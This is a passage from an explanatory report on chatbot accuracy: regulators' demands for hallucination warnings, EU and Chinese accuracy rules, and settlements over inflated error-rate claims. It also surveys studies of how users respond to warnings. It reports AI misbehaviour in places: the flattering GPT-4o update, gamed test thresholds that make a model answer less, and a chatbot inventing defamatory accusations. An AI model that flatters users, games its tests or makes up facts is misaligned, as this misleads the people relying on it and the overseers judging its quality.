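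A number in a vendor's template is evidence of what the template's writer recommends, not of what companies do. The writer may not have measured any service, and a customer may change the number or never apply it. Better evidence would be a company's own release policy, or a record of a version that it blocked for making too many errors.

### Do fixed limits invite gaming?

The Ontario purchase is a good argument for fixed limits. When accuracy is only one part of a buyer's weighted score, a product that writes bad notes can make up the points with strengths that do nothing for the patient. A minimum for accuracy prevents this. If the provider sets the limit in advance, it is also harder to excuse a bad result when a launch date is near.

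The usual objection is that people who must meet a target find ways to meet it without doing what it was meant to encourage, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Suppose the invented provider must get its error rate on attempted answers below 5%. Raising the assistant's confidence cutoff from 60% to 80% lowers the rate to 4.1%, but only because the assistant answers 100 fewer requests. The provider could also choose easier test questions or a more lenient grader.

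A second limit can block the first of these tricks. If the provider also requires right answers to at least 80% of all answerable requests, the higher cutoff fails because it lowers that share from 84.2% to 76.7%. Grading a random sample of live traffic prevents the provider from choosing easy questions, and using an outside grader removes the temptation to be lenient. These measures cost money, and a determined provider could still exploit anything they don't measure.

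China's rules leave providers considerable room to game the assessment. Providers write their own test questions, and the 2024 document lets them run the assessment themselves, although three responsible people must sign the report. The 2025 standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. If a provider used the same questions for its official assessment, a pass might show only that the model had learned those questions. The standard calls for providers to update their test questions at least monthly, but this helps only if the new questions differ enough from the old ones.

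Gaming can be unintentional. OpenAI trained the flattering version of GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage and launched it anyway.

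This is a reason to require more than passing the tests before release, but it doesn't weaken the case for blocking versions that fail them. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion and promised to block launches based on testers' judgment even when the numbers look good. However, managers could also use "judgment" to approve a version that has failed. A provider can guard against this by letting judgment block a release but never override a failed limit.

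A fixed limit also gives a provider little reason to improve once it has met the limit. A service with 91% acceptable outputs passes China's test just as one with 99% does. A rule against worsening would at least stop the better service from falling to 91%, and the provider could tighten the limit as its models improve.

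## What the law requires providers to tell users

The invented provider knows that its assistant gets 7.0% of its attempted answers wrong. If it operates in Italy, it probably doesn't have to disclose that figure, but it must tell users clearly that answers may be wrong. Other rules apply if it advertises an error rate or sells the assistant for a sensitive purpose, such as sorting emergency patients. Courts have also begun to decide how far a warning protects a company whose chatbot gives a harmful answer.

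### Three Italian cases on the duty to warn

Between April and June 2025, the Italian competition and consumer authority (AGCM) opened investigations into three chatbot providers that it suspected of not telling users clearly enough that their chatbots hallucinate. The providers were DeepSeek, a Chinese company; Mistral AI, a French company that runs the chatbot Le Chat; and Scaleup, a Turkish company that sells NOVA AI, an app that gives users access to other companies' models, such as GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude.

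AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a decision by Italy's communications regulator, quotes the notice in which AGCM set out its case against DeepSeek. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Users need to know that a chatbot can give false answers if they are to make an informed choice between DeepSeek and its competitors.
2. That choice is a "commercial decision" under Italy's Consumer Code.
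3. Without a clear warning, users will choose in the mistaken belief that the answers are fully reliable.
4. The only notice in DeepSeek's chat window, "AI-generated, for reference only", was too vague to correct that belief, and it appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian.
5. DeepSeek may therefore have broken the code's rules on unfair commercial practices.

The second premise brings free services such as DeepSeek's under the law. In its notice to Scaleup, quoted in AGCOM's *Delibera n. 80/26/CONS* (2026), AGCM said that choosing a chatbot is a commercial decision even if the user pays no money. AGCM added that a missing warning can affect later decisions too, because people use chatbots for questions about health, money and the law.

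AGCM found no warning about hallucinations on DeepSeek's homepage, sign-up page or log-in page. The terms of use stated that outputs "may contain errors or omissions" and told users not to act on them, but the terms were only in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the homepage and click a link to find them.

### How the companies defended themselves

DeepSeek told AGCM that no AI provider has found a way to eliminate hallucinations, only to reduce them, and that it was doing so by improving its training data and letting its models look up outside sources. But AGCM's complaint was about what DeepSeek told its users, not the quality of its answers. If no provider can remove the risk, users have more reason to want a warning.

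DeepSeek also argued that its users already had enough information. It said that a notice similar to the one below the chat box appeared inside answers on sensitive topics such as medicine, law and finance. Both notices used the phrase "for reference only". An Italian reader with good English might take this to mean that the answer is unofficial, without realizing that the chatbot could have made it up.

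Mistral had a stronger defense. According to AGCM (2026), it argued that everyone already knows AI systems can hallucinate. If that is true, the third premise fails, because a missing warning misleads nobody. Mistral also pointed to a help center page about errors, and said that Le Chat's answers generally advised users to check them or consult a professional where necessary. Mistral AI's *Formulario per la presentazione degli impegni*, which sets out the company's commitments, adds that new users had to accept its terms in a pop-up window before continuing.

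It is plausible that users already know chatbots make mistakes, but someone reading a confident answer about a tax deadline may not think of it at that moment. This makes the common-knowledge argument less convincing in such cases. AGCM did not have to rule on the argument, because Mistral offered to change its notices.

Mistral also argued that Italian consumer law did not apply to it before May 29, 2025, when it began promoting Le Chat in Italy with the telecoms company Iliad. It said Italians could reach its website before then, as anyone in the world could, but it was not offering them a service.

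NOVA disclosed the least about hallucinations. AGCM found no warning on NOVA's website, in its app or in its terms, and inferred the risk from the warnings shown to users of the underlying chatbots. Someone who used one of those models through NOVA therefore missed a warning they would have seen by using it directly from its developer. Any company that builds a product on another company's model can make the same mistake.

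AGCM also accused Scaleup of being unclear about which models its customers would get. The website mentioned GPT-4o and Gemini, while the App Store listing added Claude and DeepSeek. On the website, free users could get answers only from GPT-4o mini, and choosing any other model brought up a subscription offer. This affects accuracy as well as price, because users who don't know which model is answering can't look up how often it is wrong.

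### What the companies promised

All three companies offered commitments, and AGCM made them binding. The table compares the main ones, with the notices translated from Italian. The details for NOVA come from PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site.

| | DeepSeek | Mistral AI | NOVA AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date AGCM accepted | December 16, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | April 21, 2026 |
| Permanent notice in the chat window | "Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies" | "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers" | "AI answers may not be accurate", with advice to check them |
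| At sign-up | The same warning | A link to the terms | The same warning |
| Inside medical, legal and financial answers | "This answer is AI-generated. Check its accuracy" | – | – |
| Terms of service | Full Italian translation | Italian translation, with a longer passage on errors | Italian version, linked from the notice |
| Fewer hallucinations | Promised | – | – |

AGCM considered the notices from DeepSeek and Mistral effective because of their wording, language, visibility and links to fuller terms. For DeepSeek, it singled out the word "always" and the open mention of inaccuracies. The new DeepSeek notice tells users what might be wrong and, unlike the old one, what to do about it. AGCM did not assess whether users who see the notices check more answers.

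DeepSeek and Mistral use different criteria to decide who sees the Italian text. DeepSeek shows its notice in Italian to anyone who writes in Italian, but chooses the language of its terms by the user's location. Mistral uses the language of the browser or app, so an Italian whose browser is set to English will see the warning in English. It decided against using the language of the prompt, partly to limit the data it processes and partly because the page would keep changing for people who switch languages.

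Mistral also promised to use larger type and stronger contrast, and to translate its entire website within four months. Its app has room only for "Possible errors in the answers" and a link. In the longer passage in its terms, Mistral warns users not to treat the output as their "only source of truth" or as a substitute for professional advice.

#### DeepSeek's promise to reduce hallucinations

DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025) describes how the company intends to reduce hallucinations at three stages. Before training, it filters out low-quality data. In later training, it uses specially written questions and answers and a reward model, a program that scores the model's replies and penalizes hallucinations. Once the model is in use, it can search the web, and the search system favors authoritative sources.

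DeepSeek writes that the reward model brings a "significant reduction" in its hallucination rate, but it gives neither the current rate nor a target. AGCM's decision sets no target either. DeepSeek must file a report showing that it has carried out the measures, but PPC Land points out that the report need not show a measurable fall in errors. DeepSeek also describes much of the plan as already done, saying that it "has built" the questions and answers and "has optimized" the reward model. It could probably show that it had kept this part of its promise by describing that work.

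AGCM would have had to choose what to count if it had set a target. Its decision describes the aim as reducing the average quantity of hallucinations "in absolute value", which isn't the same as reducing the rate. If DeepSeek halved its error rate while its traffic tripled, users would receive 50% more wrong answers in total.

#### No infringement and no fine

AGCM closed the three cases without finding an infringement or imposing fines, according to its press release, *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026). The five-step argument therefore remains an accusation that no company has admitted and no court has ruled on, although other providers in Italy would be unwise to ignore it.

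The commitments are legally binding. If DeepSeek breaks them, AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million, and for repeated breaches it can suspend the company's business for up to 30 days. It can also reopen the case if the facts change or if DeepSeek gave it incomplete or misleading information. Enforcement might be difficult, since DeepSeek has no offices outside China. According to DeepSeek, AGCM got no response when it tried to send the opening notice in April 2025, and published the notice in its bulletin in June.

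The remedy also falls short of AGCM's first premise, that users need information about errors to choose between DeepSeek and its competitors. The three notices give almost the same warning, that the chatbot can be wrong, so a user who reads all of them still doesn't know which chatbot is wrong least often. To help users choose, the companies would have had to publish comparable error rates. AGCM did not ask for them, perhaps because nobody has agreed on how to measure them.

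### Which regulator is in charge?

Italian law required AGCM to consult AGCOM, the communications regulator, because the companies had offered their services over the internet. In all three cases, AGCOM declined to give an opinion. It argued that the cases fell under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, which AGCOM enforces in Italy.

AGCOM reasoned that a chatbot does the work of a search engine because it searches the web, collects what others have published and combines it into a single answer. The introduction to the EU's AI Act mentions that AI systems may be provided as intermediary services, and gives a chatbot that searches the web as an example. AGCOM concluded that DeepSeek met this description because it has a "Search" button.

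AGCM replied that DeepSeek searches the web only if the user switches that function on, and even then not always. To illustrate, AGCM's staff typed "Hi, how are you?" in Italian into both Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida with a similar title, while DeepSeek said it was fine and asked how the user was. Chatbots also write poems and solve mathematical problems, which involve no search.

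This argument will weaken as chatbots search more often. In Le Chat's case, AGCM could say only that the model searches when a question calls for it and that users can turn search off. AGCM's better legal point was that the DSA treats a search engine as one kind of intermediary service, so AGCOM first had to show that a chatbot passes on, temporarily stores or hosts other people's information. In AGCM's view, AGCOM had not shown this.

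AGCM's last argument applies regardless of what a chatbot is. The DSA leaves consumer protection law in place, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that consumer law gives way only to rules that are incompatible with it and leave companies no room for maneuver. A company can both comply with the DSA and warn its users about errors. AGCM therefore went ahead, but AGCOM reserved the right to take its own action, so a chatbot provider in Italy may have to satisfy both authorities. They disagreed about who should enforce the rules, but AGCM never suggested that users did not need a warning.

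### Declaring accuracy under the EU AI Act

The AI Act goes further than the Italian notices for some systems by requiring accuracy figures. These "high-risk" systems include those used for listed purposes, such as hiring, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the central rule that these systems must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and that their instructions for use must declare that level and the metrics used to measure it.

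The version of the Act in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the instructions to state the accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. When appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system works for particular groups of people. If a medical system did worse with children than with adults, one average for all patients would probably not be enough.

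These instructions are for deployers, the organizations that use a system in their work. An employer that buys software to rank job applicants must receive its accuracy figures, but Articles 13 and 15 do not require anyone to pass them on to the applicants. These articles also do not normally apply to a general chatbot, because the high-risk category depends mainly on what the provider intends the system for. For example, ChatGPT does not become a medical device when someone asks it about chest pain. The Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but people cannot learn from this how often it is wrong.

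#### No minimum, and no agreed method

China's standard for generative AI sets numerical limits, such as a minimum of 90% acceptable outputs, but the EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. Recital 74, in the Act's introduction, ties that level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. Article 15 also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

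Until such methods exist, the provider has to choose a metric, decide how to balance it against others, select the test data and judge what level is good enough. Each choice can change the result. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort 1,000 emergency patients, of whom 50 need urgent care. A system that labels every patient "not urgent" is right about 950 of them, so its provider could declare an accuracy of 95%. If the provider instead declared the share of urgent patients the system recognized, the figure would be zero.

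A regulator could object that 95% accuracy of this kind is not "appropriate" for an emergency ward. The hospital could also notice the problem, because the provider must name the metric. But neither could point to a minimum in the Act that the system had failed to meet.

Technical standards were supposed to fill this gap, since the Act presumes that a system meeting them complies with the corresponding rules. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published their first standard for high-risk systems, which covers how providers should manage quality within their organizations. The others are still in development.

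#### When the duties begin

The delay in the standards is one reason the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from August 2, 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law took effect on July 27, six days before that date. The new timetable is:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
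| Systems for purposes listed in the Act, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The website artificialintelligenceact.eu, which reproduces the text of the Act, lists the same two dates for Article 15, so as of December 2026 the Act does not yet require any provider to declare an accuracy figure. A provider that publishes one voluntarily must still be able to support it.

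### When a company advertises its error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records, and at least four large Texas hospitals used it. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000.

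These are the same number, since 0.001% is 1 in 100,000. A hospital that read them as separate results would need to know how a critical hallucination differs from a severe one, and how serious an error could be without counting as either.

In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces, alleging that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing. According to Healthcare Dive, it stood by its error rate and stressed that the settlement involved no money. No court examined the evidence, so the case did not establish the software's true hallucination rate.

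#### How much evidence would the claim need?

A company that claims a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000 has to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations, according to the rule of three. If it finds one, it needs to check about 474,000. If its checkers catch only 80% of severe hallucinations, it needs to check 375,000 even if they find none.

Pieces had enough summaries, having recently announced that its software had generated more than 5.4 million. Checking 300,000 of them at five minutes each would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Software could screen the summaries first, but the company would still have to measure how many severe errors the screening missed.

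A smaller check of 3,000 summaries that found no severe hallucinations would show only that the rate was probably below 1 in 1,000. Even if the true rate were ten times the advertised limit of 1 in 100,000, a check of that size would have about a 74% chance of finding none. Across 5.4 million summaries, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 5,400 severe hallucinations, compared with 54 at the advertised limit.

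Whether the advertised limit applies to claims or to summaries matters just as much. If it applied to claims and each summary contained 20 of them, as many as 1 summary in 5,000 could contain a severe hallucination, or 1,080 in all. A hospital needs the rate per summary, because a doctor reads the whole summary before treating the patient.

The settlement requires any advertising that uses such metrics to define them clearly, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its figures. A definition shows a hospital what the company counted, while an audit tests whether it counted correctly, so a hospital would ideally have both. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement lasts five years but that the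 attorney general can cancel it after one year on request.

#### Workado and the wrong test material

The company Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the claim was false, misleading or unsupported. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing on general-purpose content found an accuracy of only 53%. Tossing a coin would score about 50%.

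Workado claimed that its tool was more than 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text, according to the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. The company said it had developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing. Even if the tool had been 98% accurate on academic papers, that figure would have misled a customer who wanted to check blog posts.

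Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* dates the final order to August 28, 2025. According to the FTC, the order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detection tools work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement.

The order binds only Workado, whose tool is meant to detect AI-written text, not answer questions. But the order rests on a general ban on deceptive business practices, which also covers chatbots. It is less clear what evidence counts as reliable. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) predicts that companies will need to provide information about how they trained and tested a model, but notes that the standards are still developing.

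Suppose the invented provider advertises its assistant as "93% accurate". That figure is true of attempted answers, but the assistant correctly answers only 84.2% of the requests it should answer. A customer could easily assume that the 93% covers all requests, so the provider should state that it covers only attempted answers. The provider should also avoid rounding up to "95% accurate", because its sample of 860 answers supports a range of about 91% to 94.5%.

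Cases like these discourage false precision, but they may also discourage companies from publishing error rates at all. A company that publishes a rate may have to defend it, whereas a regulator is unlikely to challenge as false a statement that a chatbot "can make mistakes". The Italian cases did not change this, since AGCM accepted warnings without figures.

### What a warning does for liability

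A warning that satisfies a regulator does not necessarily protect a company from a lawsuit. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian case from February 2024, the airline lost even though it had published the correct information. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him that he could book a flight at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow the discount after a trip.

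Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have followed the link, and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

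The decision does not bind other courts and did not address a prominent notice like the Italian ones. Its reasoning still suggests a limit to such notices. Advice to check the answers is sensible when a general chatbot discusses medieval history, but it is a weaker excuse when a company's own chatbot describes the company's prices, because the company is where a customer would go to check them.

Warnings helped OpenAI more in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

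The court reasoned in part that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. OpenAI warned users that ChatGPT could produce false information, and ChatGPT had responded during the same conversation that it could not open the link Riehl gave it. Riehl had seen it produce made-up information before, and he soon established that the accusation was untrue and never published it.

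A notice does not defeat every defamation claim. The court also found that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault and that he had suffered no damage. The case would have been much harder for OpenAI if a reader had believed the accusation and repeated it. The notice is also lost when someone copies an answer into an email, so the recipients may have no warning.

The two cases involve different kinds of harm. Moffatt relied on a false answer and lost money, and the tribunal asked whether his trust was reasonable. Walters's claim depended on how someone else, who was using ChatGPT, understood its output. A general warning helps a company more in a case like Walters's, where it can show that the reader had reason to doubt the statement.

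German courts may be less receptive. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim order against xAI after its chatbot Grok falsely claimed on X that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact. The court treated the claim as the company's own statement, although Grok had written it. An interim order requires a company to act quickly, but it is not a final judgment.

#### False statements about people in EU data protection law

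The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people another way to challenge false answers. Personal data must be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that is not. People can also demand that a company correct false data about them, without having to show that anyone believed it or that they lost money.

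A warning does not satisfy this rule. In a 2024 report on ChatGPT, a taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, said OpenAI should tell users that the output might be biased or made up, but concluded that such measures were "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". A warning in a chat window can therefore help a company under consumer law but still leave it in breach of data protection law.

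A low error rate may not be enough to comply with the law, because each person has the right to correction. If a chatbot is right about 99.9% of the people it describes, the remaining 0.1% can still complain. But the law takes into account what is reasonable and what the data is for, so one wrong answer does not automatically put the company in breach.

Correcting a model is also harder than correcting a database. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT kept stating the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block information about him. Blocking would have stopped the false answers, but ChatGPT would then also have refused harmless questions about him that it could have answered correctly.

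## How users respond to warnings and accuracy figures

Most studies of notices like those AGCM accepted in Italy found little or no change in what people did. Messages about a particular answer look more promising, but they can backfire.

### What a warning should achieve

The aim of warnings and accuracy figures is appropriate reliance, meaning users act on right answers and check or reject wrong ones. Making users trust every answer less is different and may not help them.

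Suppose a user and an assistant disagree on 100 questions, and each is right on 50 of them. Without a warning, the user follows the assistant 80% of the time, both when it is right and when it is wrong.

| | Right answers followed, of 50 | Wrong answers followed, of 50 | Correct decisions, of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No warning | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Warning that lowers all reliance equally | 25 | 25 | 50 |
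| Warning that helps the user spot errors | 40 | 25 | 65 |

Both warnings reduce the number of wrong answers the user follows from 40 to 25, so a study that measured only this would rate them equally. But the first warning also makes the user reject 15 more right answers, which cancels out the benefit. With a more accurate assistant that was right on 90 of the 100 questions, the same fall in reliance would reduce correct decisions from 74 to 50.

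Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measure appropriate reliance by dividing the share of correct advice people follow by the share of incorrect advice they follow. This ratio is 1.0 in the first two rows of the table and 1.6 in the third.

Users can also check an answer before deciding whether to rely on it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, therefore distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Someone may doubt an answer but still follow it, or check it and miss the error. Nearly all of the 18 studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured doubt directly, so it is often unclear at which step a warning failed.

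### Permanent general notices

Many chatbots show everyone the same notice, whatever the question. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a notice on medical students who were using ChatGPT to diagnose cases. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the notice did not change how the students used the chatbot's advice.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT's own notice in an experiment with 603 American adults in six groups. Most groups read a misleading article that ChatGPT had written in favor of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The notice had no significant effect on readers' trust in AI or on how much the article influenced their views. A longer passage explaining why AI makes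 mistakes reduced trust in AI, but not the article's influence.

In a second experiment with 620 people, a correction worked better. Telling readers that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading reduced the article's influence by 0.36 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.) But a provider can issue such a correction only once it knows about the error. The article was also deliberately persuasive, so the results may not apply to ordinary errors, such as a wrong date or dose.

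In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) showed 508 German adults a chatbot's answers about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Half also saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might be of poor quality. The notice did not significantly affect trust. Its effect size (Cohen's f) was 0.07, compared with 0.55 for people's existing attitudes to chatbots. The result was much the same when the researchers excluded the 55% of participants who had failed an attention check, so inattention alone does not explain it. But the chatbot's answers were accurate, so lower trust would not have been an improvement.

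A more specific notice can change users' opinions of a chatbot without reducing its influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. Two other banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. These lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but users remained about as sure they were in the right and were no more willing to repair the relationship. The experiment was about flattery, and Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether warnings about hallucinations are similarly limited.

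Bo and colleagues report the most favorable result for a general notice. They gave 400 paid participants difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time, and then answered again. One group saw a reminder to verify the information under every piece of advice, another saw the model's least certain words highlighted, and a third got advice that only implied the answer.

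| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Advice only | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Advice with a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Advice that implied the answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio. The other two made people follow less of both kinds of advice, much as the unhelpful warning did in the example above.

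This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the reminder had no effect, a difference this large would appear about 4% of the time, and this was one of three such comparisons on the logic questions alone. A common correction for three comparisons requires a figure below 1.7%. The reminder also did not significantly improve people's final accuracy, and it did not improve the ratio when they estimated the number of beans in a jar.

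### Do people stop noticing the notice?

A notice that works the first time may fail once someone has seen it hundreds of times. Bo and colleagues raised this possibility, known as alarm fatigue, but did not test it.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short texts with no notice, a small notice, a bold one or a banner at the top. The position made no significant difference to how much people said the notice had influenced them. For texts about AI, the banner scored 3.11 out of 5 and no notice scored 3.12. Todkar interprets this as a sign that people ignore familiar banners. But a notice that wasn't there cannot have influenced anyone, so the score of 3.12 for texts without one suggests that the question was a poor measure. Each person also rated only about ten texts, too few to show the effect of months of use.

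One of Todkar's participants found the notice reassuring because it made the AI seem aware of its limits. If many users react this way, a notice could increase trust in wrong answers.

People's habits can change as they use a chatbot, even if they remember the advice to check. In an experiment reported by MIT News in June 2026, a fifth of participants gradually moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting a chatbot's guidance. One participant recalled that the chatbots had stressed checking several sources. A provider could test for alarm fatigue directly by showing the notice to a random half of new users and comparing how often each half opens sources in the first week and the third month.

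### Warnings inside sensitive answers

A warning can also appear within an answer about health, law or money, as DeepSeek has promised in Italy. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, tested something similar on 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. They saw screenshots of a chatbot's answers about travel or services and about poor sleep. For half of the participants, each answer also had source labels and a short panel advising them to check it.

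| | Without the additions | With the additions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intention to check, of 7 | 4.41 | 4.72 |
| Intention to rely on the answer, of 7 | 5.03 | 4.97 |
| Opened the source information | 27% | 42% |

The additions increased people's intention to check by about half a standard deviation, more than the general notices did. But the differences in how many people opened the source information and in intention to rely on the answer were not statistically significant. The labels were generic, such as "authoritative source A", and did not lead to evidence for the answer. A real service with such labels might encourage people to check without giving them the evidence they need to do so.

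In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 medical conversations with a chatbot. Disclaimers in the answers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion. Participants trusted inaccurate advice less, but 11% to 36% still judged it accurate, depending on the case. The researchers did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, so they could not isolate the effect of the disclaimers.

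### Uncertainty in the wording

A chatbot can also express doubt about one statement, for example with "probably" or "I'm not sure". *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations. When the researchers adjusted the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people judged its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. General notices have rarely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

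This approach depends on models' wording matching their confidence, which it does not reliably do. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research showing that models seldom hedge, including a 2023 study in which they reported an average confidence of 94% regardless of how good their explanations were. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports that when models do hedge, their wording does not reliably track their certainty.

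Readers may also misinterpret a hedge. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a study in which expressing a medium level of uncertainty increased trust, perhaps because it seemed honest. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, people generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its answers were tentative. A provider therefore needs to test its hedging phrases on users as well as check them against the model's accuracy.

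### Displayed confidence and accuracy

Stating confidence as a percentage is more precise than saying "probably", but it may not help users make better decisions. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people could not tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

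Confidence scores can still help users decide which answers to check. Of the invented assistant's 860 attempted answers, 100 have confidence scores between 60% and 80%, and 29 of those are wrong. Users who checked only these 100 could find nearly half of the assistant's 60 errors. If they knew only that the assistant was 93% accurate, they would have to pick answers at random and would find about seven errors in 100 checks.

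How a service displays its uncertainty also affects how users respond. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment on three types of display. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at spotting errors. Marking uncertain relationships within the answer made people click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the marks instead. A single rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their final answers.

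None of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' review appears to have tested an overall accuracy figure for a service. The closest was a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people were given descriptions of when an AI tended to fail. These descriptions helped them catch errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. This suggests that an error rate for each subject would be more useful than one average, but researchers still need to test such rates on chatbot users.

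### Longer answers and sources

Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Longer answers are also more likely to include an error, so users may be most confident in the answers that most need checking.

Sources help users spot errors more than explanations do. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and Liao, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation visibly contradicted itself.

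A provider may have a commercial reason not to make it easier to check answers. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) reports that showing people web search results helped them detect hallucinations but made them rate the AI lower. A provider that judged its design by user ratings alone could remove a feature that helped people find errors.

Many users will not check a chatbot's answers even when they can. Yazan (2026) found that people kept relying on wrong answers although they had access to web search. Whether they checked depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, not on the answer. People who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, while those who used ordinary web search did not. The people who chose to consult another AI may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that a second chatbot helped.

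### How often models add their own warnings

Warnings inside medical answers seemed to be disappearing by 2025. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave successive generations of models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, and searched the outputs for medical disclaimers. Two later studies found far more disclaimers.

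| Test | Text questions | Medical images |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sharma and colleagues' earliest models (2022 for text, 2023 for images) | 26.3% | 19.6% |
| Sharma and colleagues' 2025 models | 0.97% | 1.05% |
| Low back pain (published August 2026) | 82.8% | 28% |
| Hip X-rays (published June 2026) | – | 60.0% to 96.9% |

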